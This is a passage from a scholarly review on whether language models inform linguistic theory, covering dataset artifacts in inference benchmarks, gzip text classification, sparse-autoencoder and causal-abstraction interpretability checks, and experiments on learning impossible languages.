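An experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, described in Futrell and Mahowald's article, comes close to this ideal case. Ahuja's team trained networks on English-like text in which every verb came right after its subject. The text could contain "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Such text fits two rules equally well, that a verb agrees with its subject and that it agrees with the noun just before it. When the networks were tested on sentences where the rules conflict, they preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are", as English speakers do. Nobody had built the subject rule into the networks, and no training sentence required it.

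The training task affects which rule a network learns. McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues used the same data but a more realistic training task, and their networks learned the rule based on sentence structure.

Millière makes a similar argument in *Language Models as Models of Language*, but pays more attention to the conditions under which a model learns. He thinks successful models plausibly undermine the claim that nobody could learn grammar from examples alone. Testing the weaker claim, that children could not learn grammar from what they hear, requires models that learn under conditions similar to children's. He considers it "somewhat premature" to say that language models have refuted Chomsky.

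Researchers can also remove text that might help a model learn and test whether it still succeeds, an experiment they could not run on a child. Misra and Mahowald did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unexpectedly goes with a plural. They deleted all such phrases from a collection of 100 million words, and models trained on the rest could still handle new ones, probably by generalising from more common related phrases. Seeing examples of the pattern is therefore not necessary for learning it.

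Millière points out that failures are harder to interpret than successes. Yedetore and colleagues trained two types of network on 9.6 million words of speech to children, and neither learned the structural rule for yes/no questions. Children might succeed where these networks failed because children can also see what people are talking about and get replies. But if supporters of the models counted every success and excused every failure, their position would be hard to test. The failure is at least evidence against the claim that these types of network can learn the rule from this much speech.

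Results on rarer constructions also conflict. Suzuki and Sugawara report that Ziv and colleagues found many models poor at sentences such as "Which article did you file without reading?", where "which article" is the object of both "file" and "reading". Johnsen found that models trained to follow instructions generally reflected hierarchical structure in their judgments of such constructions.

A how-possibly explanation also has to be credible. Schelling's model persuades people because they know that households move and care who lives next door. A network trained on trillions of words is a less credible stand-in for a child, but it is still a counterexample to any claim that doesn't specify the amount of text. Suzuki and Sugawara add that a result becomes more credible if it appears in networks of different designs.

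### From possible to actual mechanisms

Suzuki and Sugawara adopt two requirements from Cao and Yamins for a model to provide a how-actually explanation. First, the model must receive the same type of input as people, perform the relevant task and broadly predict people's behaviour. Second, its internal states must match the brain's, in the sense that the kind of conversion that relates one person's brain activity to another's also relates the model's internal states to a person's brain activity.

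They think that some vision networks meet both requirements. These networks recognise objects in natural images and make errors similar to those of people and monkeys. The networks' layers also match successive areas of the visual system. Language models do well on grammar tests, but Suzuki and Sugawara conclude from reading times and brain recordings that they don't yet qualify.

They would place each study on a continuum between how-possibly and how-actually explanations, and they see training on child-sized amounts of text as a move towards the how-actually end. This seems doubtful, because using less text makes a how-possibly explanation more credible without turning it into another kind of explanation. A network that learns a rule from 100 million words instead of a trillion is a better counterexample to the claim that children need innate help. But it may still apply the rule in a way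 that no child does, and only evidence about the mechanism in people could show otherwise.

### Why explaining a model takes linguistics

Researchers also depend on linguistics to explain the models. Opitz, Wein and Schneider include interpretability among the areas where NLP still relies on linguistics. The filler-gap study shows why. "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" have little in common on the surface except "the lion ate". Someone who had never heard of fillers and gaps would have no reason to look for a mechanism shared by the two sentences, or to choose verb agreement as a control.

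Futrell and Mahowald say that anyone who wants to understand language, in a brain or in a model, has to use the concepts of linguistic theory or reinvent them. They contrast this view with the pessimism they see among AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago. If language could not be reduced to simple rules either, nobody could explain a language model in terms that people understand, and the same might be true of speakers.

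Success with linguists' concepts is some evidence against this pessimism, but researchers who look only for categories they already know may miss others. Futrell and Mahowald discuss what it would mean to search a network for c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's structure, and not find it. In "Mary's brother saw himself", c-command helps explain why "herself", referring to Mary, can't replace "himself". A failed search could mean that the researchers used the wrong method, that the network does without a relation people need, or that people don't need it either.

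Even so, a linguistic concept can be useful where a network fails to match it. Most grammars predict that a gap works the same way whether the filler is one clause away or two. Pythia's mechanism does not carry over between the two cases. Comparing this result with the prediction shows how the model differs from the theory and gives researchers a reason to test whether speakers differ from it too.

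## Whether a well-explained model has learned anything about language

When researchers find a mechanism inside a language model, as in the filler-gap study, they hope it reflects something the model learned about language. Even if their explanation is accurate, the model may have learned only a quirk of its training data. It may also have learned nothing, in which case the method would have found the same structure in random numbers.

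### Answering without reading the question

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A program receives a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a second sentence, the hypothesis. It should answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. Bowman and colleagues built SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, in 2015 by showing photo captions to crowd workers and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind for each caption.

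In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to label hypotheses without seeing the premises, a task that should be impossible. The classifier uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

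To explain these scores, Gururangan and colleagues looked for words that occur unusually often with one label. They used pointwise mutual information:

log [ P(word and label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

Suppose a word appears in 3% of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If the two were unrelated, 1% of hypotheses would be contradictions containing the word. If the real figure is 2.4%, the ratio of the real figure to the expected one is 2.4, and guessing "contradiction" whenever the word appears will be right 80% of the time.

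Words like "nobody", "no" and "never" pointed to contradiction. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Entailed hypotheses tended to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", while neutral ones often added a reason or a purpose. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

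The workers had apparently found quick ways to do a repetitive job. Some of these may have come from the instructions, whose only example turned the caption about running dogs into "There are animals outdoors" and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". A researcher could test this by giving other workers a different example. The explanation of the classifier shows how people write when they have to contradict one caption after another, but not how anyone decides whether one sentence follows from another, which the task was supposed to measure.

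More advanced networks picked up the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues called a test example easy if their classifier got it right from the hypothesis alone, and hard if it didn't. The best of three networks scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such networks rely heavily on these clues. This is fair, but the network must also have made some use of the premise. The classifier gets every hard example wrong by definition, so a network that used only the classifier's clues would have scored about zero on them.

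A model could have done well on SNLI just by comparing words. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A program that answered "entailment" whenever the hypothesis contained no new word would be right about 96% of the time on those examples, but they make up only about 3% of the dataset. It would also wrongly conclude that "The dog chased the cat" entails "The cat chased the dog." The rule works in SNLI because workers seem to have produced many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2018 that InferSent, a network with one of the best SNLI scores of its time, relied on word-level shortcuts.

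Gururangan and colleagues list similar findings for other tasks. One task is to pick out the object in a picture that a phrase refers to. Cirik and colleagues found that complex models did well at this task even when they received no phrase. An explanation of such a model's choices, however good, couldn't refer to language.

Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word then predicts the other two labels. Some easy examples also involve real inference, such as concluding that something is an animal because it is a dog.

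### Shortcuts in newer data and models

By the early 2020s, the best systems outscored people on many language benchmarks. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a collection of ten tasks on which systems had beaten the human scores in six. In one example, the passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, the question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. Someone who understands the passage would answer no and be marked wrong. Tedeschi and colleagues note that a system can still give the official answer to such questions by exploiting accidental correlations between the training and test examples, which people cannot find. Explaining how the system got this point would therefore mean explaining a mistake in the data.

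Researchers have since used language models to write new inference data, and the problem has come back. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested three such datasets and found that classifiers could again label the hypotheses without the premises. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on those of other models than on SNLI. This suggests that language models share some writing habits that the crowd workers didn't have. Someone who explained one of these classifiers would learn how language models write when asked for a contradiction.

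The old clues were still affecting new models in 2026. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a model that was given only the hypotheses from SNLI. Its confidence averaged 84% for contradictions, where its top clues were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never", but only 58% for entailments. Product-of-experts training gives less weight to examples that are easy for such a model. Without this training, the main model's accuracy on SNLI was only 0.20 percentage points lower. This is weak evidence that the training taught the main model to reason about both sentences, because a model can also score well on SNLI by using the clues. A better test would use hypotheses that people wrote under different instructions.

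These results concern models trained on the labels of one dataset. A general-purpose model that is just asked whether one sentence follows from another has had less opportunity to learn that dataset's quirks, unless its training text included the examples. Such models may have their own shortcuts, but researchers can't assume they are the ones from 2018.

### Sorting texts by how well they compress

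Programs such as gzip make files smaller by replacing repeated strings with short references to their earlier occurrences. Two football reports share many strings, so they compress better together than a football report and a recipe do. Benedetto and colleagues proposed using this to classify texts in 2002, according to *Low-Resource Fast Text Classification Based on Intra-Class and Inter-Class Distance Calculation* (2024). Jiang, Yang and colleagues made the idea famous with *Less is More* (2022), which reported that gzip beat BERT, a widely used neural network, on five datasets unlike the text BERT had learned from, four of them in languages with few resources for NLP.

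Let C(*a*) be the length of text *a* after compression and C(*ab*) the length of two texts compressed together. One can then define a distance between them as

2 − (C(*a*) + C(*b*)) / C(*ab*)

Suppose each text takes up 400 bytes when compressed alone. If two football reports take up 600 bytes when compressed together, the distance between them is 2 − 800/600, or about 0.67. If a football report and a recipe take up 780 bytes together, their distance is about 0.97. The program needs no training to classify a new text, because it just finds the closest labeled texts and gives the new one the label that most of them have.

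Opitz (2023) explains in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* that Jiang and colleagues' scores were too high. They mostly used the two closest texts, and when those had different labels, they counted the answer as correct if either label was right. A real program would have to choose between the labels without knowing which was right. Suppose that for 100 texts, both of the closest texts have the right label in 60 cases, only one does in 30, and neither does in 10. Their method gives a score of 90%, while choosing at random between the two labels would give 75% on average.

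Opitz recalculated the scores with random choices and added two simple methods. One measures how many words two texts share, and the other learns a weight for each word from the training data. Both ignore word order. The table gives the percentage of texts each method classified correctly on three sets of news stories, and the average over seven datasets.

| Method | Kinyarwanda | Kirundi | Swahili | Average of seven |
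| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gzip, ties counted as correct | 89.1 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 82.0 |
| gzip, ties decided at random | 82.8 | 80.7 | 84.2 | 73.0 |
| Shared words, ties decided at random | 82.5 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 74.4 |
| Learned word weights | 88.9 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| BERT | 83.8 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 88.1 |

With the original counting, gzip beats BERT in all three languages, but it loses in all three with the fair counting. Opitz excluded an eighth dataset, in Filipino, from the average because its training and test texts appeared identical.

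These methods can be explained without interpretability research, since the code for the shared-word distance fits on half a page. This distance ignores every word of three letters or fewer, so it can't distinguish "The minister has resigned" from "The minister has not resigned". It still does about as well as gzip, so the longer words in a news story are often enough to identify its topic. This is an unsurprising fact about news stories and has nothing to do with grammar.

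The Kirundi result is odder. Keeping only words of up to three letters gave a score of 83.9%, almost the same as the 84.0% for longer words, whereas in Swahili the same change lowered the score from 83.4% to 54.5%. Short words seem unlikely to carry that much information about a story's topic, so the Kirundi stories may contain some other clue, such as a phrase that one newspaper repeats. Opitz doesn't investigate this.

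The success of gzip with news depended on the task. When Opitz used it to classify tweets as positive or negative, with 1,000 labelled examples of each, it got 55.7% right, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The learned word weights got 69.2%.

Simple methods like these can refute claims about what a task requires, much as how-possibly explanations do. If a program that ignores word order classifies 88% of news topics correctly, a neural network's matching score is no evidence that the network has learned any syntax. It may have learned some, but researchers would need another task to find out.

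### Naming the features of a random network

A dataset shortcut is at least something a model has learned, but research shows that some methods produce convincing explanations even for untrained networks.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the internal states of a larger one, using only a few of its many units at a time. In their main experiments, the autoencoder had 64 times as many units as the state had numbers, and only 32 units could be active at once. Researchers hope this limit will make each unit stand for one feature of the text, such as a mention of economic development.

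There are far too many units for people to name by hand, so Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters described them. For each unit, it received passages that strongly activated the unit and wrote a description of what they had in common. To score the description, the same model then received passages with certain words marked and judged from the description whether those words had activated the unit. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

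Heap and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training started
- a model whose weights are all random, but with the same averages and spread as the trained ones
- a similar random model that keeps the trained vectors for the vocabulary
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a word appears, so that even two occurrences of "security" have nothing in common

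They trained autoencoders on the states at different layers and scored 100 units from each. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The autoencoders also often rebuilt the states of both versions with similar accuracy. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

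The examples suggest why random networks do so well. In the untrained model, one unit responded to the word "trainers", whether these were sports shoes, people or medical simulators. In a fully random model, a unit in layer 20 responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described this unit as standing for people or entities with authority over something, which sounds sensible but is wrong. A random network still gives each word the same vector every time, and its later layers preserve much of this information, so the autoencoder can recover which word is present.

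Such a unit may accurately describe the little that a random network does, but all anyone can learn from it about language is that the same words recur. Heap and colleagues also consider whether a random network's states are easier to split into features than its input. They find some evidence for this in small artificial examples but leave the question open.

They did find a measure that separated the versions. For each unit, let *p*ᵢ be the share of its total activity that falls on word *i*. The entropy of the unit is

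−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A unit that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

High entropy alone proves little, because units in the random control models also had high entropy, responding to all sorts of words for no reason that anyone could describe. In the trained model, however, some units had both high entropy and a high score, which means that they responded to many different words and a description still captured what these words had in common. In the random models, descriptions tended to be worse for units that responded to more words.

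Heap and colleagues' result is about average scores, and they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. An average score can be just as high when most of the units merely detect single words, so researchers who report one should also report the score for a random version of the same network.

### Finding any algorithm in any network

Causal interventions show that a part of the network affects its output, so they seem safer than descriptions. But Millière's demand for simple matching schemes hinted at a problem with them, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the problem is serious.

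They studied causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. One of their tasks is to continue the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm checks whether the giver is the person named first. If so, it outputs the second name; otherwise, it outputs the first. The result of this check is the algorithm's only internal variable.

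Suppose a researcher runs the algorithm on the mango text but replaces the result of the check with the result from a text in which the first person is the giver. The algorithm then outputs "Kristi". If the network works the same way, the corresponding replacement in its internal state should make it output "Kristi" too.

To do so, the researcher needs to know where the network stores the result of the check. An alignment map converts the state into a new list of numbers of the same length, without losing information, so that some of these numbers hold the variable. The researcher swaps in those numbers from the other text, converts the list back into a state and lets the network continue. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. The researcher trains the map to make this percentage as high as possible.

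Most researchers allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the space of possible states. The filler-gap study was stricter still and looked for a single direction. However, the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under a few conditions:

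- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs lead to different internal states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

The proof uses an unrestricted map as a look-up table. Each input produces a distinct state in the network, so the map can record the value that the algorithm's variable should have in that state. For each combination that a swap could produce, the map can then supply a state from which the network gives the required output, which the third condition guarantees exists. Because the map has to contain all the relevant facts about the network and the algorithm, its success doesn't show that the network works like the algorithm.

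In practice, flexible maps succeeded even where the theorem doesn't apply. Using neural networks as maps, Sutter and colleagues aligned the algorithm for the names task with randomly initialised Pythia models at 100% accuracy, though these models couldn't do the task. They also aligned it, less accurately, with fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithms were known. The expressions "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)" and "*q* and (*p* or *r*)" always have the same truth value, but a network can compute them by different steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow the first expression and another to follow the second. With linear maps, accuracy was essentially perfect for the algorithm each network used, but only about 75% and 65% for the one it didn't use. With non-linear maps, this difference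 almost vanished. Oh and Jin had warned that two programs can give identical outputs and still work differently inside. The non-linear maps were too flexible to distinguish such programs, even though the method was designed to examine their internal workings.

### How researchers have responded

One remedy is to keep the maps simple. As the largest Pythia model in the experiment learned the names task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with its performance. But linear maps would miss anything a network stores in a more complicated way, as some small networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because flexible maps can find an algorithm anywhere, while linear maps rest on an assumption about how networks store information. They are inclined to trust the linear results here but say they cannot justify this formally.

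A second response is to compare maps of different complexity. A map with eight layers reached nearly 100% accuracy both before and throughout training, and one with four layers came close, apart from a dip early in training. As training went on, maps with only one or two layers became sufficient. This suggests that training had organised the information in a way that simpler maps could use. Researchers can see this change if they report the simplest map that succeeds, rather than only the accuracy of the best one. But nobody has established how simple a map has to be before its success counts as a discovery about the network.

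In their most convincing check, Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on entirely new names. In the main experiment, the training and test texts were different but could contain the same names. With new names, even the flexible map failed on the untrained model, so its 100% result there had apparently depended on familiar names. On the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly and a linear map did reasonably well. Sutter and colleagues therefore think that generalisation should play a central part in causal abstraction.

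Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the framework on similar grounds. They are inclined to accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. Someone who has such a map can control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such match explains anything. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried.

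Their example is a child who sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. A pair of identical shapes matches a pair of identical faces, and a pair of different shapes matches a pair of different faces. If the child succeeds by judging each pair as "same" or "different" and then comparing the judgments, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or covered too little. An arbitrary map gives no such prediction because it covers only the states used to build it.

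There is some evidence that a good match helps with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find the variables a model uses to decide whether a price lies between two numbers. Those variables helped predict whether the model would still succeed when the task changed in an irrelevant way, such as when the price was in Turkish lira.

This defence saves causal explanation but concedes a lot. Many readers would take "the network implements this algorithm" to be a discovery about that network, but on the minimal definition it could be true of almost any network. The discovery is then in the predictions, so researchers who claim to have found a grammatical rule in a model should say which unfamiliar sentences the model will get right and which it will get wrong.

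High accuracy can also mislead because it is measured only at the output. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built ten simulated systems with agreed explanations and tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish those explanations from deliberately broken versions. Only causal measures did so reliably, and only if they included interventions on the parts that the explanation left out.

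For the names task, this would mean changing the numbers that supposedly have nothing to do with the check and seeing whether the answer changes. Méloux and colleagues propose a measure that includes this step, and it passed every test, sometimes with as few as 30 interventions. But they already knew how the parts of their systems corresponded to the explanation, and finding that out is most of the work in explaining a language model.

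### Which checks an explanation has to pass

No single check is enough, because the failures have different causes. The table lists the failures each check would expose and those it could still miss.

| Check | What it exposes | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide part of the input | A classifier that doesn't need the premise | A network that reads both sentences but only compares their words |
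| Run a shallow model on the same task | A task that doesn't require grammar | A quirk of the data that only a large network can exploit |
| Apply the method to an untrained network | Features such as "Stark", and maps that do the network's work | Shortcuts such as "nobody", which a network has to learn |
| Test on new words or names | A map that depends on familiar examples | A shortcut that works with any words, such as word overlap |
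| Change the parts left out of the explanation | A cause that the researcher overlooked | A complete explanation of a shortcut |
| Collect new data in another way | Habits of the people or models who wrote the old data | Features that any network would show on any text |

The comparison with an untrained network matters for the same reason that van Deemter asks how probable the data are under competing theories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has a 50% chance of having learned some grammatical feature, and that a method gives high scores to 90% of networks that have learned it. If the method also gives high scores to 85% of networks that haven't, a high score raises the probability from 50% to only 51%. If it gives high scores to 5% of them, the probability rises to 95%. A researcher who never tries the method on an untrained network doesn't know which case applies.

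Beating the untrained network shows only that training made a difference. An explanation that a network trained on SNLI treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction would easily pass this check, and it might also be faithful, simple and good at predicting the network's answers to new SNLI examples. But the pattern would fail in ordinary text, where people use "nobody" without contradicting anyone. An explanation should therefore count as evidence about language only if the pattern it describes also appears in texts that weren't written for the dataset.

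## Whether findings about language models hold for human speakers

Human speakers might handle a real pattern of English, such as what questions and clefts have in common, differently from a language model, even if the model has learned the pattern and researchers have correctly explained how the model handles it. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, illustrates the problem with two aliens whose species evolved separately from ours for billions of years. Within a year, they absorb nearly everything ever written and learn to converse superbly. They also let scientists experiment freely on their brains. Resnik asks why anyone would expect those brains to work like ours.

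Resnik considers it unreliable to argue that language models must work as humans do because they are so good at something so human, and calls this the "argument from amazingness". Sharks and dolphins catch similar prey by different means, and two computer programs can reach the same answer by different steps. Resnik mentions programs for the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8...), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program starts with the first two numbers and adds forward. Another works backwards, so to find the 20th number it first computes the 19th and 18th, each of which requires computing the two numbers before it, and so on. Both output 6,765, but the first needs 18 additions and the second needs 6,764 because it keeps recalculating the same numbers. An observer could tell the programs apart by timing them, but not from their answers alone.

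The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description. The two programs are the same at the computational level, which concerns the problem they solve, but differ at the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps they take. The implementation level concerns the physical medium, and either program could run on a chip or on paper. Resnik argues that language models are poor models of people at all three levels. Their hardware is clearly unlike a brain, and nobody has given a good reason to expect models to follow the same steps as people. Even if models and people solved the same problem, researchers would still have to connect a description of that problem to what happens in a brain in real time.

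Futrell and Mahowald think the alien scenario fairly describes the current situation, and that it would be "scientifically negligent" not to study the aliens. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't answer Resnik's question. Dolphin scientists who studied sharks, for example, could not conclude that dolphins sense electric fields just because sharks do.

Medical researchers face the same problem with laboratory animals. Resnik notes that they prefer mice for studying tumours, because mice share the relevant genetic pathways with people, and ferrets for studying influenza, because ferret lungs are similar to human lungs. In both cases, the researchers had evidence of a shared mechanism before they drew conclusions about patients. For language models, this evidence has to come from comparing the models with human speakers.

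### Matching a model's parts to a brain's

The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a standard for such a comparison in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements map plausibly onto elements of the mechanism behind it. Their full requirement, quoted in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), is that the model's variables correspond to the mechanism's components, activities, properties and organisation, and that the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the components.

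A program might decide whether to use a pronoun before it searches for a word. It meets the requirement only if speakers have a brain state that corresponds to its decision variable. That state must determine whether the speaker uses a pronoun, and changing it must change which words the speaker then looks for.

No neural network would meet the requirement if every unit needed a counterpart in the brain, but the brains of two people don't match cell by cell either. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) therefore replace the requirement with two looser tests, one of a model's behaviour and one of its internal states. Suzuki and Sugawara adopt both tests. Resnik rejects the paper's argument that hard problems have few solutions.

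To relate one individual's brain activity to another's, vision researchers often use a weighted sum. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the responses of *n* neurons in one monkey to a picture, they predict the response *b* of a neuron in another monkey as

*b* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

The weights must stay the same for every picture. If weighted sums are enough to map one monkey's responses to another's, they must also be enough to map the network's responses to a monkey's. This keeps the map from doing computation that researchers then credit to the network, which is what made the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues misleading.

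Some object-recognition networks come reasonably close to passing both tests. Their early layers best predict activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Middle layers best predict V4, an intermediate area, and late layers best predict the inferotemporal cortex, which is important for recognising whole objects. A huge network with a single layer would fail even if it named every object correctly, because it would have no separate layers to match these successive areas.

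A how-possibly explanation doesn't have to pass either test. Whether evidence from language models supports a stronger explanation depends on how closely the models resemble people in how they learn and process language, and how closely they resemble the human brain.

### Languages that people supposedly can't learn

If models learn as people do, they should have trouble with the same things. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". On this view, a language that no child could acquire would be just as easy for a model to learn as English.

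Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim with GPT-2 small. They altered every sentence in a collection of English text according to a rule and trained new networks from scratch on the result, five for each language. These were some of the rules:

- Random shuffle: put each sentence into a new random order.
- Fixed shuffle: choose the order by the length of the sentence, so that all sentences of ten words change in the same way.
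- Even-odd shuffle: take every other word, then go back for the rest. "He cleans his messy desk today" becomes "He his desk cleans messy today".
- Reversal: write the sentence, or part of it, backwards.
- Counting: put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb.

They measured success by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 16 means that the network's uncertainty about what comes next is equal to that of a choice among 16 equally likely options. After about 500 training steps, the networks differed clearly. Those trained on ordinary English reached lower perplexities sooner, while those trained on random shuffles did worst and those trained on fixed shuffles did second worst. The counting rules were also harder for the networks to learn than a control rule that puts the marker directly after the verb.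 The networks could still learn to count, and causal interventions showed that they did so with a fairly natural, modular mechanism.

The random shuffle is weak evidence about which languages the networks learn more easily. Ten different words can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so shuffling them can add up to log₂ 3,628,800 (about 21.8) bits of randomness to a sentence. Even a perfect learner would have a higher perplexity on such a language. The fixed and even-odd shuffles make a fairer comparison because a reader who knows the rule can undo them. Each altered sentence is then exactly as probable as the original, so a perfect learner would do equally well on both, and any worse result on the altered version is due to the network.

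Bowers and Mitchell draw the opposite conclusion from this research in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025). They point out that the hardest language consisted of random shuffles and that networks learned several other impossible languages easily. They argue that infants learn human languages quickly because infants have expectations that the networks lack. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the 2024 study, reply that every impossible language in it was harder than English. Both descriptions can be true if some of the impossible languages were only slightly harder.

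The control for counting also has a problem. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) cites a reply by Hunter, who objects that Kallini and colleagues don't compare impossible languages with ones based on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. The control rule puts the marker right after the verb, which a learner can also treat as counting, with zero words instead of four. The networks may just prefer short distances. A better control would put the marker after the verb's object. In "They clean his very messy bookshelf", this rule and the counting rule put the marker in the same place, since the object has four words. In "They clean the bookshelf on Monday mornings", the object rule puts the marker after "bookshelf" and the counting rule puts it after "Monday".

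A preference for short distances would still be interesting because words that help predict each other tend to be close together in human languages. Futrell and Mahowald see such a preference as a bias that helps networks learn language but isn't specific to it. The experiment therefore supports a how-possibly explanation of why some languages are easier to learn than others. It doesn't show that children find the same languages hard for the same reason.

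It is also uncertain what people can learn. Futrell and Mahowald cite an experiment by Musso and colleagues in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. But the participants were adults who already had a first language and may have solved the impossible version like a puzzle. The claim about impossible languages concerns children acquiring their first language, and it would be unethical to test it by raising a child on shuffled English.

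### Larger models and other languages

GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its English control, as a percentage.

| Altered language | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
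| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

The gaps are smaller for the larger models of each family, except for the random shuffle. For Llama, fully reversed English was even 0.5% easier than the control. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, and can therefore master an impossible language as long as its rule preserves the meaning. A random shuffle can change the meaning, for example by turning "The earth revolves around the sun" into "The sun revolves around the earth".

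Size can't be the whole explanation. The smallest Qwen model has a sixth as many parameters as the Llama model but smaller gaps in every row. Qwen's gap for the fixed shuffle didn't shrink between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The large models had also learned from ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered languages. They may only have had to learn to unscramble English, much as an adult can learn to read sentences backwards. This is a different task from acquiring backwards English as a first language, so the results don't overturn those of Kallini and colleagues.

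Studies with small networks don't all agree either. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss, or prediction error, of 0.83 for a GPT-2 trained on natural language and 1.81 for one trained on reversed language. In Jia and colleagues' test, reversing English raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 1.1%. Reversal doesn't change how much information a sentence contains, so the large difference in the first study probably reflects a detail of the set-up, such as how the text was reversed or divided. That difference also rests on a single training run for each language.

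Comparing each language with an altered version of itself may be too easy a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network reaches a perplexity of 20 on English, 23 on shuffled English, 35 on Finnish and 39 on shuffled Finnish. The network does better on the real version of each language, but it also does much better on shuffled English than on real Finnish, which children learn without trouble, so no perplexity cut-off would separate the possible languages from the impossible ones.

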